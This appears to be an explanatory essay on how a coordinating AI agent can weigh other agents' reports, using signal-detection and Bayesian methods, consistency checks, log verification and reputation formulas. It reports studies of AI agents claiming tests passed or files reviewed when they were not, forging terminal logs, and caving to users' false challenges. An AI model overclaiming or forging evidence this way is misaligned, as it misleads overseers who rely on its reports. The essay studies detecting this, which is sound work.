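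Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth-bias. Averaged over the three prompts, their three main reasoning models called 59% of reviews truthful, against 71% for the non-reasoning models from the same companies. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model, so a builder can't infer how readily a model believes what it is told from whether it is a reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasoning model called 79% of reviews truthful, against 55% for its non-reasoning one. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model left out of the average, called 94% truthful under the neutral prompt.

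They also call models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, when they recognize most truths and few lies. But the user in this experiment expressed no opinion about the reviews, and a strong tendency to answer "true" explains the pattern without sycophancy.

Discrimination is hard to measure when a model leans strongly toward belief or doubt. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 believed 99% of truths and 90% of lies, so its accuracy was 54.5%, close to chance. Its d′ was still about 1.04, higher than o3's, but would have been 0.77 if it had doubted one more of the 100 genuine reviews. When a receiver believes nearly everything, the estimate of its discrimination depends on its few rejections, so the builder needs many more test reports.

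### How leaning shifts with the setting

The same model can believe most statements of one kind and disbelieve most of another. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were lying. It judged 71.7% of people truthful when they described their feelings about friends, but called more than three-quarters of them liars when they denied cheating under interrogation.

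In one of the lie-biased studies, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University account of the research. Its leaning was about +0.97, and its d′ was only 0.21, which is roughly what people achieve. At these rates, the model would have been right about 26% of the time if 90% of the speakers had been honest.

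How often the model called interviewees liars didn't match how often they lied. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of liars and truth-tellers was realistic. It seems to have reacted to the interrogation setting rather than to how many interviewees were lying, although a swing like this could be sensible, since people may lie more often under interrogation than when talking about friends.

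This is a problem for any fixed trust setting, such as a standing instruction to be "moderately skeptical". A builder might tune that instruction on friendly status updates, then find the same coordinator rejecting sound reports after a failed deployment, when the messages read more like an inquiry. Even a perfectly steady leaning would be wrong for some reports, because the ideal leaning is −0.65 for the coding agent's test results and +2.7 for its claims about intermittent bugs. The builder has to measure the right setting for each kind of report.

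Newer models show the same sensitivity to instructions. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models the core principles of seven theories of deception and collected 39,200 judgments of 700 statements. Models guided by truth-default theory called 88.1% of statements truthful. Models guided by the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check, called only 32.2% truthful. Accuracy varied far less, from 50.9% to 58.8%. The theories mostly changed which way the models guessed when a statement contained little evidence of whether it was truthful. In half of the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the theorists' publications, which made no difference to accuracy (54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without).

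Leaning can therefore be adjusted on purpose. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to spot AI-written texts, with a prompt that put the share of such texts at either 20% or 80%. Changing the stated share moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons, though, c did not move at all, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whichever share the prompt gave. Changing the order of the answer options also moved c, by 0.78. Telling the coordinator that 90% of these reports are true is therefore worth trying, but the builder should check that it had the intended effect.

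### Users who push back

In reviews and interviews, a model only has to give a verdict. A user who disagrees with the model also wants it to change its answer. In experiments by Basta and colleagues, simulated users disputed both correct and incorrect answers. H is therefore the share of correct challenges that the model accepted, and F is the share of incorrect challenges that it accepted.

The users simply disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook, or repeated themselves. The table shows each model's lowest and highest values across those four kinds of pressure. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B because that model gave in to at least 96% of challenges of each kind, too many for reliable estimates.

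| Model | Range of d′ | Range of c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1.58 to 1.72 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.50 to 1.75 | −0.13 to 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.45 to 0.68 | −1.66 to −0.47 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.32 to 0.89 | −0.97 to −0.51 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.44 to 0.85 | −1.08 to −0.56 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.39 to 0.84 | −1.01 to −0.72 |

OpenAI's two GPT-6 models were the only ones whose leaning changed much more than their discrimination under pressure. When users persisted, these models became more willing to give in to right and wrong users alike, so they still told the two apart about as well as before. In DeepSeek and the Ministral models, discrimination changed about as much as leaning. These models were already inclined to give in, and some kinds of pressure also made them worse at telling right users from wrong ones.

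Models were misled most often when the user cited a textbook. Users never said what the book contained, yet DeepSeek gave in to 97% of wrong users, who cited an invented book, and 93% of right users, who cited a real one. Forceful wording added little. Models that gave in mostly did so at the first challenge, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often to stronger statements. This suggests that a reference a coordinator can't open, such as "confirmed in the build log", is more likely to mislead it than an emphatic tone.

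Basta and colleagues also tried to fix this with an instruction to change an answer only when a fresh check or a sound argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut GPT-6 Luna's concessions to wrong users from 6.7% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's acceptance of correct challenges from 60.8% to 31.9%. It mostly made the model less likely to change its answers. Discrimination barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.86, while leaning rose from 0.60 to 1.40.

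These d′ values are an imperfect measure of a model's general ability to judge challenges, because the users were right about one set of questions and wrong about another. Recognizing a correction on the first set may be easier for a model than defending its answer on the second.

### Claims that nobody asks the model to judge

A receiver can also accept a false claim because it never considers whether the claim is true. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context, to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. In linguistics, accommodation means accepting what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue. Someone who hears "my sister is picking me up" usually accepts that the speaker has a sister.

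The same can happen with agents' messages. If the coding agent writes "since the fix passes all tests, I've started on the next bug", the main point is the next bug, and the coordinator may accept the claim about the tests without judging it. As with people, asking the coordinator to judge the claim directly would not reveal this, so the builder should also include false claims as background in ordinary messages and see whether the coordinator acts on them. Small differences in phrasing may matter too. *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) compares 16 models and finds that some ways of expressing a belief persuade them more consistently than others, and that larger models are generally less swayed.

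### Stated trust and acted-on trust

It would be easier to ask the coordinator how far it trusts the coding agent. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers predict a model's behavior. They paired each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) with a copy of itself and tried to build trust through friendly small talk, a scripted conversation, or by telling the model it had a trusting relationship with its partner.

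They then measured trust in three ways. The model answered a questionnaire, designed for human couples, about how dependable and predictable its partner was. In investment games, it decided how much money to entrust to its partner. Finally, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, and they recorded whether the model changed its answer. They used the same argument however the trust had been built, so any extra persuasion came from the relationship rather than better reasons.

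All the methods of building trust made the models easier to persuade. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed after small talk, even though small talk made it especially easy to persuade. In the investment games with the highest stakes, efforts to build trust made DeepSeek entrust less money to its partner. Across the methods, questionnaire scores had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the behavioral measures.

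So a coordinator's statement that it is "appropriately cautious" about the coding agent is poor evidence of how it will treat the next report. Its builder should count how many reports it accepts. How often it checks them is another behavioral measure, though it has its own complications. Many questions in the persuasion test had sensible arguments on both sides, so a model that changed its mind was not necessarily wrong. The test therefore measures how readily a model changes its mind, but not how well it judges when it should.

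### Reports from other agents

Most of this evidence comes from models judging human writing or responding to users. It shows that how much models rely on what they are told varies widely and can change with wording. The figures may not apply to agents reading each other's reports, which can include evidence that hotel reviews lack, such as test logs. Training may also teach a model to defer to users in ways that it doesn't defer to other agents. Buyl and colleagues found that merely telling a model its partner was another AI did little to increase its trust.

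In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested models in a situation closer to the coordinator's. Four small open models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When the peers were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%. Unanimous correct peers had a weaker effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

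If the 51.5% is treated as H and the 62.9% as F, discrimination is negative, at about −0.3. This understates the models' discrimination, because the questions they had got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped. The differences between individual models are more informative. Faced with unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and fixed 98.2% of its wrong ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and fixed 5%. Their leanings were about −1.9 and +1.3. Replacing Qwen with Gemma would turn a coordinator that accepts almost any report into one that accepts few. Asking the models to reflect before finalizing their answers made them less likely to change either right or wrong answers.

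False material can do harm even when every agent is honest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents misleading passages written by a language model. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while an irrelevant one typically lowered it by at most six. They recommend instructing agents to be skeptical as an easy first defense. Since Basta and colleagues' instruction also blocked valid corrections, a builder should test such a defense on true passages as well as false ones. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) adds that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left, so one receiver's readiness to believe can affect agents that had no contact with the original source.

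None of these experiments tests how readily a coordinator believes claims such as "the fix passes all tests", so the coordinator's builder has to measure this. The best test cases are real reports that can be checked against logs. Invented falsehoods may be easier to spot than the real ones that Yang and colleagues found alongside genuine edits and passing checks. The coordinator should receive the reports in the same format and with the same instructions as in normal work, and the builder should record whether it acts on them.

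Testing a model on 100 true and 100 false reports would typically measure its leaning to within about 0.2 and its discrimination to within about 0.4. If one report in ten is false, collecting 100 false ones takes about 1,000 reports. The results apply only to the model and instructions tested, so changing either requires a new test.

The builder can use the results without making the coordinator less credulous, by treating its verdicts as evidence and taking its doubts seriously. The coordinator that believed 95% of true reports and 80% of false ones would doubt 5% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Its doubt therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 1/4, and lowers the odds that the fix passes from 9:1 to 2.25:1 (a probability of 69%), well below the 5:1 needed to merge. Its belief has a ratio of only 0.95/0.80 and raises the probability from 90% to 91%.

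## Checking a report for consistency

Judging a report only by how it reads should barely change what the coordinator believes. The coordinator can learn more by checking whether the report is consistent with itself, with the coding agent's answers to later questions, with facts the coordinator already has, or with records the coding agent did not control. Each of these checks is stronger than the one before, because a false claim is less likely to pass it.

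### What a pass and a failure are worth

Let a be the share of true reports that fail a check, and b the share of false reports that fail it. Then

likelihood ratio of a failure = a ÷ b

likelihood ratio of a pass = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)

A pass is therefore strong evidence only if most false reports would have failed. The table applies this to "the fix passes all tests", starting from 90%. The rates in the first three rows are invented for illustration. Yang and colleagues measured those in the last row for an automated check of agents' claims against logs.

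| Report compared with | True reports that fail | False reports that fail | Belief after a failure | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 4% | 12% | 75% | 91% |
| Answers to later questions | 10% | 40% | 69% | 93% |
| What the receiver knows | 5% | 50% | 47% | 94% |
| Records outside the reporter's control | 2.2% | 87% | 19% | 99% |

The coordinator needs odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, before it merges. At these rates, failing any of the checks should stop the merge. Passing one doesn't change the decision here, because the coordinator would have merged anyway, but it could for a fix with higher stakes.

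The coordinator can't multiply the likelihood ratios from several checks as if the checks were independent. An agent that believes its own mistake may write a consistent report and then answer questions about it consistently, so passing the second check adds little evidence beyond passing the first.

### Comparing the report with itself

A report fails this check if its parts can't all be true. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, a coding agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when four more would make 10. The four files were real, so the failure discredited only the number. In the running example, the coding agent might write that the fix passes all tests and then mention two that it skipped.

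Passing a consistency check is only weak evidence that a report is true. A language model can write a coherent report whether or not it ran the tests, and an overstated claim, the most common kind of false claim in those cases, need not contradict anything else in the report.

The receiver also has to notice the contradiction, which is harder when it reads several reports together. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this in over a million trials with six models, all since superseded: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, then gave its own estimate.

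In one scenario, an investment team wanted to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank and one of the customers might put it at 45–48%, while an analyst reported 75%, based on 2,400 accounts. The researchers varied how the analyst presented the figure. Some versions gave no method, some used irrelevant jargon, and some described a sensible method, with or without valid statistics. The crucial version described the same sensible method but gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for 2,400 accounts.

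Anyone can check that interval from the other numbers in the message:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) = 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

95% interval = 75 ± 1.96 × 0.88, or about 73.3% to 76.7%

The interval should be about 3.5 points wide, but the analyst's was 0.06 points wide, nearly 60 times too narrow. The width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval that narrow would require about eight million accounts.

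The other two scenarios had subtler flaws. A marketing analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 (the probability of a result at least this strong if the advertising had no effect) from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to choose which seven regions see the advertisements, so the analyst's method could not give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. A public health analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measures so noisy that the highest correlation to expect was about 0.75.

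### Why models overlook flaws they can find

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models one claim at a time and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval in 95–100% of cases. Five of the six identified the impossible correlation in 75–97% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. The six models caught the impossible p-value in only 0–23% of cases. They also criticized every valid claim. An objection alone therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the specific flaw the model named was informative.

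The researchers then measured how far the analyst pulled a model's estimate away from the other sources:

pull = (model's estimate − others' average) ÷ (analyst's figure − others' average)

Pull measures how far an estimate moves from the others' average toward the analyst's figure. If the others average 46% and the analyst reports 75%, an estimate of 60.5% is a pull of 0.5. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a sensible method gave the analyst considerable pull, and valid statistics added more. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. When asked which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for an analyst who gave only a bare figure, so they were not just moving toward a precise number.

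The 74% is an average over scenarios that differed a good deal. The researchers also calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate. In the customer scenario, the analyst's share with Opus 4.5 was 60% with a method alone, 72% with a valid interval and 60% with the impossible one. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, so these three models gave the bad interval almost no credit. They should have given the analyst less influence than with a method alone, because an impossible figure is evidence that the analyst is careless or dishonest. In the public health scenario, all six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one, including the five that usually caught the flaw when they saw the claim alone. This is the clearest case of models failing to use an ability they have. The marketing result is weaker evidence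 of this, since the models mostly couldn't find that flaw.

Models that noticed the flaw often still relied on the report. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval around an analyst's figure of 49% "suspicious", but still gave the figure significant weight and settled on 52–55%, although the other sources averaged about 82%. Pradhan and Goley also tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish valid from impossible figures using the internal activations of Qwen and OLMo. It could when the claim appeared alone, but it performed close to chance when the claim appeared among other sources.

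Telling the models to "think carefully and critically evaluate all sources" had almost no effect. Two more specific instructions, one to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and one listing the kinds of flaw to look for, had a larger effect. With the list, the influence of impossible statistics on Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.45, but the influence of valid ones also fell by 0.30. This is probably because a model that isn't distinguishing good figures from bad can respond to a call for criticism only by demanding more of every source. The instruction then raises the model's skepticism more than it improves its ability to tell good evidence from bad.

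Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction produced selective judgment, but that conclusion seems slightly too strong. Telling Opus 4.5 to verify statistics reduced the influence of impossible figures by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. With Qwen, however, the list of flaws increased the influence of both.

The results suggest checking each report alone before combining them. Pradhan and Goley did not test this and leave remedies to later work, but their findings show two ways it could go wrong. A reviewer asked for "any issues" would object to every report, so it should have to name a specific flaw and show the calculation. (A short program could check an interval's width without a language model.) The coordinator might also read the reviewer's warning and trust the figure anyway, as Sonnet did even after flagging problems itself. It would be safer to remove the impossible figure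 and flag its source before the coordinator sees the reports together.

### Asking the reporter again

Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, note that earlier studies had found liars no less consistent across interviews than truth-tellers, although people often expect a liar's story to change. Presumably, liars deliberately repeat themselves. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, point out that truth-tellers never report everything they know at first, so their accounts vary as they add details when asked again, and a new detail should not be mistaken for a contradiction.

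Repeated questioning detects lies better when the liar can't just repeat a prepared story. Masip and colleagues asked specific questions about an alibi, including its minor details, demanded quick answers, and repeated the interview a week later without warning. According to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018), both consistency and evasiveness distinguish liars from truth-tellers in this kind of interview. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of research on people who lie together, describes a similar result for pairs questioned separately. Lying pairs agreed with each other less than honest pairs did, but only on questions they had not expected, such as where things were in a room.

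These findings concern people, who have to remember their lies. A coding agent asked the same question twice in one conversation still has its first answer in its context and can copy it. An honestly mistaken agent will also give the same answer twice. A second "yes, all tests pass" therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A change of answer can mislead too, since some models abandon correct answers when a user merely disagrees. If the coding agent responds to "are you sure?" by apologizing and withdrawing its claim, the coordinator has learned little. The response is much more useful if it names a failing test, because the coordinator can run that test.

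The best questions make the agent recheck its work. When the user in the to-do case asked how the count had jumped from 6 to 14, the agent listed the files and corrected itself. The coordinator could ask how many tests the coding agent skipped and which files changed after the run.

### Comparing the report with what the receiver knows

A coordinator often has facts that a false report would contradict. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on" a proposed change to the code. The project had merged that change over an hour before the agent created the fix. A coordinator that knew when the merge happened could have rejected the claim without reading any code. The four-second test run from earlier is weaker evidence of a false report, because it has innocent explanations.

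Passing the check is stronger evidence that a report is true when a false report would have been less likely to match the facts the coordinator knows. If the coordinator knows only that the project has tests, almost any report will match. If it knows that there are 214 tests and that three of them need a database, fewer false reports will match.

It also matters when the receiver reveals what it knows. Police researchers developed a method called the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer asks for a free account first and discloses the evidence late and gradually. Liars tend to leave out or deny incriminating facts, and so contradict evidence they don't know about. In an example from Vrij and colleagues, the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited a railway station, and later reveals camera footage of the suspect collecting a package there at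 a particular time. A guilty suspect may by then have denied being there, or may change the story to fit each disclosure. An interviewer who starts with the footage lets the suspect invent an innocent explanation that fits it.

The effects are large for this field. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies in which liars and truth-tellers differed by 1.06 standard deviations in how consistent their statements were with the evidence. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives a 95% interval of 0.70 to 1.43 for that estimate, and lists 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25) from a later analysis. When people judged strangers without evidence, the gap was only 0.24, enough for about 55% accuracy. By the same calculation, a gap of 1.06 would allow 70% accuracy, and a gap of 1.72 would allow 81%.

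The larger figures call for some caution because the later analysis, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), found signs that small studies had inflated some of its effects. Late disclosure still drew more contradictions than early disclosure when Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) had 101 people play suspects guilty of theft in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*. Because nobody played an innocent suspect, the experiment can't show how often late disclosure leads innocent suspects to contradict themselves.

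Methods that judge only the content of a statement do less well. One of the best-known methods scores a statement for signs of real experience, such as specific details and unexpected complications. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on an optimistic estimate, a threshold that catches 95% of lies would also flag 75% of true statements as lies. A verdict of "lie" at that threshold would lower the coordinator's belief only from 90% to 88%. Vrij and colleagues observe that interview methods seem to work better the more independent evidence they use, but add that researchers designed the experiments on one such method, strategic use of evidence, so that the interviewer would have evidence to use.

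Innocent people also contradict the evidence, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate. The coordinator should do the same when a report contradicts its own information, which may be out of date.

To apply the method, the coordinator, before mentioning what it knows, would ask the coding agent which version of the code it tested, what command it used and how many tests ran. If it instead asked "you ran all 214 tests on the latest version, right?", the agent could just agree. Withholding evidence matters less with a mistaken agent than with a lying one, because a mistaken agent has nothing to hide. But it still prevents the agent from repeating the coordinator's own facts as if they were confirmation.

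### Comparing the report with records

Checks against records show how unreliable an agent's claim to have finished its work can be. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. Each full set would fit in every model's context window. The researchers checked each agent's tool-call record to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

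By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents increased coverage, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

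Agents covered every file in 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. If they claimed full coverage in all 366, 47% of such claims were true, and if they claimed it in fewer, the share was lower. A coordinator that uses a base rate of 90% for reports that tests passed should therefore use a much lower one for "I reviewed every file". It should also ask what the agent left out. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 100 reviews, but did not disclose a gap in 54.

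*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' final messages with the state of the system they were working on. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed success 45% and 47% of the time, respectively. But most attempts succeeded, so if every successful agent said so, 88–89% of the claims of success in those two fields were true, very close to the coordinator's 90%. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but the evidence comes from one type of task, and Advani calls for more tests before concluding that the checking is the cause.

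Access to a record doesn't guarantee that a receiver will use it well. Advani had five language models, all now old, read complete transcripts of airline, retail and telecom tasks and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Under every prompt, each model had at most a 65% chance (a d′ of about 0.5) of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would give 50%. Confident language in a transcript made the judges more likely to believe the task was complete, whether or not it was. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it had not seen in training.

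Checking one claim at a time seems to work better than checking a whole report at once. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs of real coding sessions and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4.2% of the faithful ones. Their second method, FaithDetector, had the same model split each report into claims and compare each one with the log, guided by a list of common errors. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2.2% of the faithful ones. If an agent were 90% confident that a claim was faithful, a flag from the first method would lower its confidence to 39%, and a flag from FaithDetector would lower it to 19%.

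These rates apply only approximately to the claim "the fix passes all tests" because they cover claims of every kind, including unsupported ones that happen to be true. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their human labels and the detector may share some errors.

The coordinator must check the report against a record that the reporter could not have written or edited. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 86 incidents in which coding assistants claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence, and 53 in which they forged evidence, such as terminal logs. A log pasted into a message is part of the report, so it allows only the weakest check. The coordinator should read the log that the testing software saved, or run the tests itself.

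Even a genuine record can be incomplete or irrelevant. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study filtered a code checker's output down to a line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found an error. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. To check the claim "the fix passes all tests", the coordinator needs the complete log and must confirm that the run covered the full set of tests on the exact version it is about to merge.

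The coordinator can make this easier by asking for checkable details from the start. Vrij and colleagues report that truth-tellers give more of these details than liars do, and that asking for them roughly doubles the gap, from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents state which version they checked, under what conditions, where the supporting record is, and what they have not verified. For example, a coding agent might report that all 214 tests passed on a named version, say where the testing software saved the log, and state that it had not tried to reproduce the original bug.

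## Keeping a record of each reporter's reliability

When the coordinator checks a report against a log, it also learns something about the reliability of the agent that sent it. If it saves the result, it has evidence about that agent's next report before checking it. A track record is a count of how many of a reporter's earlier claims proved right and how many proved wrong. The coordinator has to turn that record into a probability that the next report is right.

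### From a count to a probability

Suppose the coordinator has checked 20 of the coding agent's claims that a fix passes all tests, and found 18 right and 2 wrong. The obvious estimate is 18/20, or 90%. But the same rule would give 100% to an agent that had been right once. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a more cautious estimate for online marketplaces:

estimate = (right + 1) ÷ (right + wrong + 2)

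This gives the coding agent 19/22, or 86%. An agent with no record gets 50%, and one whose only report was right gets 67%. The formula assumes that, before any evidence, every level of reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each level after every result. The updated probabilities form a curve called a beta distribution, and its average is the estimate.

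The curve also shows how uncertain the estimate is. With 18 right and 2 wrong, the agent's true reliability has a 95% chance of lying between about 70% and 97%. With 180 right and 20 wrong, the range narrows to about 85–93%. A single merge decision depends only on the average, but when the record is short, one new result can change that decision. At 19 to 3, the odds are 6.3:1 and the coordinator should merge. One more failure makes them 19 to 4, or 4.75:1, which is below the 5:1 the coordinator needs.

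The coordinator usually knows more than this formula assumes, because it knows that 90% of such reports are true. Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, let the estimate start from a base rate:

estimate = (right + C × base rate) ÷ (right + wrong + C)

Here C is the number of results that the base rate counts as. With C = 2 and a base rate of 90%, a new agent's estimated reliability starts at 90% and falls to 60% if its first result is a failure. With C = 20, it falls only to 86%. C should be large if agents are all about equally reliable, because one failure is then mostly bad luck, and small if their reliability varies widely. Jøsang and Haller also extend the method to more than two outcomes, so a builder could count overstated claims separately from false ones.

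### Reporters that change

An old record can mislead if the agent has since changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new result. In one of their examples, an agent gets 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Using the first formula, the coordinator would keep merging until the fifth failure. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the first failure would lower the odds to 4.7:1, and the coordinator would stop merging.

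An estimate that adapts this quickly rests on few results. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than 10, so the first formula can never give more than 11/12, or 92%. An agent that is consistently right 90% of the time would have counts of about 9 and 1, for an estimate of 10/12, or 83%. That is exactly the threshold for merging, so the coordinator would reject many sound fixes. Starting from a base rate of 90% corrects the average, but a typical failure would still lower the estimate to 82.5%. With a factor of 0.99, the counts can add up to as much as 100, which makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change. The best factor depends on how often reporters change, and a builder who knows when an agent changed can discount its record at that point instead.

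### Separate records for separate kinds of claim

Suppose the coding agent makes 90 claims about passing tests, of which 90% are right, and 10 claims to have found the cause of an intermittent bug, of which 30% are right. Its overall record is 84%, which is too low for its claims about tests and far too high for its claims about bugs. Keeping a separate count for each kind of claim solves this, but each count covers fewer claims. A new count can start from other agents' average on the same kind of claim.

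In *Σ-Mem*, Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) built a system that judges an agent by its past results, giving more weight to those on questions similar to the current one. They tested it with three small models, chosen for their strengths in math, answering from documents, and coding, on six benchmarks outside those fields. Choosing a model by its record alone, without reading its answer, gave about 60.7% accuracy. A majority vote gave 59.1%, and the best single model gave 57.5%. Knowing in advance which model was best on each benchmark would have given 60.8%, so the records captured nearly all of the available benefit, which was small.

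Feng and colleagues also changed which model was reliable. When the change was strongest, the records helped all five models they tested as coordinators, and raised the weakest model's accuracy from 46.2% to 71.1%. But a record that mixes results from before and after a change can be worse than no record. When half of the history supported the old pattern and half the new one, the records lowered the accuracy of all but the weakest model by two to four percentage points.

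### Unlikely claims from a reliable reporter

For the claim "the fix passes all tests", the 86% is already the probability that the report is true, because the record consists of similar reports. Multiplying it by the 9:1 starting odds would count the base rate twice. But an unusual claim needs its own starting odds.

Suppose the coding agent blames a test failure on a bug in the compiler, and only 1% of such failures have that cause. If the agent is equally reliable on true and false claims, it blames the compiler in 86% of the cases where the compiler is at fault and 14% of those where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 19/3, or about 6.3. The odds that the compiler is at fault rise from 1:99 to about 6.3:99, a probability of only 6%. In 10,000 failures, the agent would blame the compiler correctly 86 times and wrongly 1,350 times.

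The assumption of equal reliability matters a great deal here, because an agent can misdiagnose a failure in many ways, and few of them involve the compiler. If it wrongly blamed the compiler in only 1% of cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 86, and the probability that the compiler was at fault would be 47%. So for rare claims, the coordinator needs to know how often the agent makes that kind of claim when it is false, and the agent's overall accuracy is a poor substitute.

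### Whether language models use a track record

A language model may ignore a track record it has been given. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed models a question, two other agents' answers, and the same agents' answers to five earlier questions. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. The history didn't mark which answers were correct, so the models had to work that out. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, on math and coding questions in this form.

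The researchers tested whether the models used the agents' track records by reversing the agents' reliability on the final question. A model that trusted the agent with the better record should have done much worse. Accuracy changed by −5.4 to +2.7 percentage points when the agents showed their reasoning, and by −10.8 to +8.2 when they gave only answers. The models had mostly judged the current answers and ignored the records.

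But the models depended heavily on the agents' answers. When the researchers made both agents wrong, accuracy fell by 30 to 68 points. Qwen, given only the agents' answers, dropped from 73.0% to 5.4% on math. The same model trained to work alone scored 64.9%.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The model first receives only the history and writes a profile of the other agents that names the most reliable one. It then receives the profile, the current question and the current answers, but not the history. Because the current answers are hidden during the first stage, a persuasive one can't influence the profile. Even without training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7% when it was given only answers.

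In a harder test with four other agents, one was always right and three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The table compares models that saw only the current answers and reasoning to models that also had a profile. The researchers trained the two Qwen models for the task and used the larger models without training them for it.

| Model | General knowledge, no history | General knowledge, with profile | Science, no history | Science, with profile |
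|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 82.2% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

On general knowledge, the smallest model with a profile beat Qwen 3-30B without one (81.1%). Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% on science when it saw answers without the reasoning behind them, but there were only 40 science questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. Gains were smaller and less consistent when the other agents were four ordinary models answering as well as they could.

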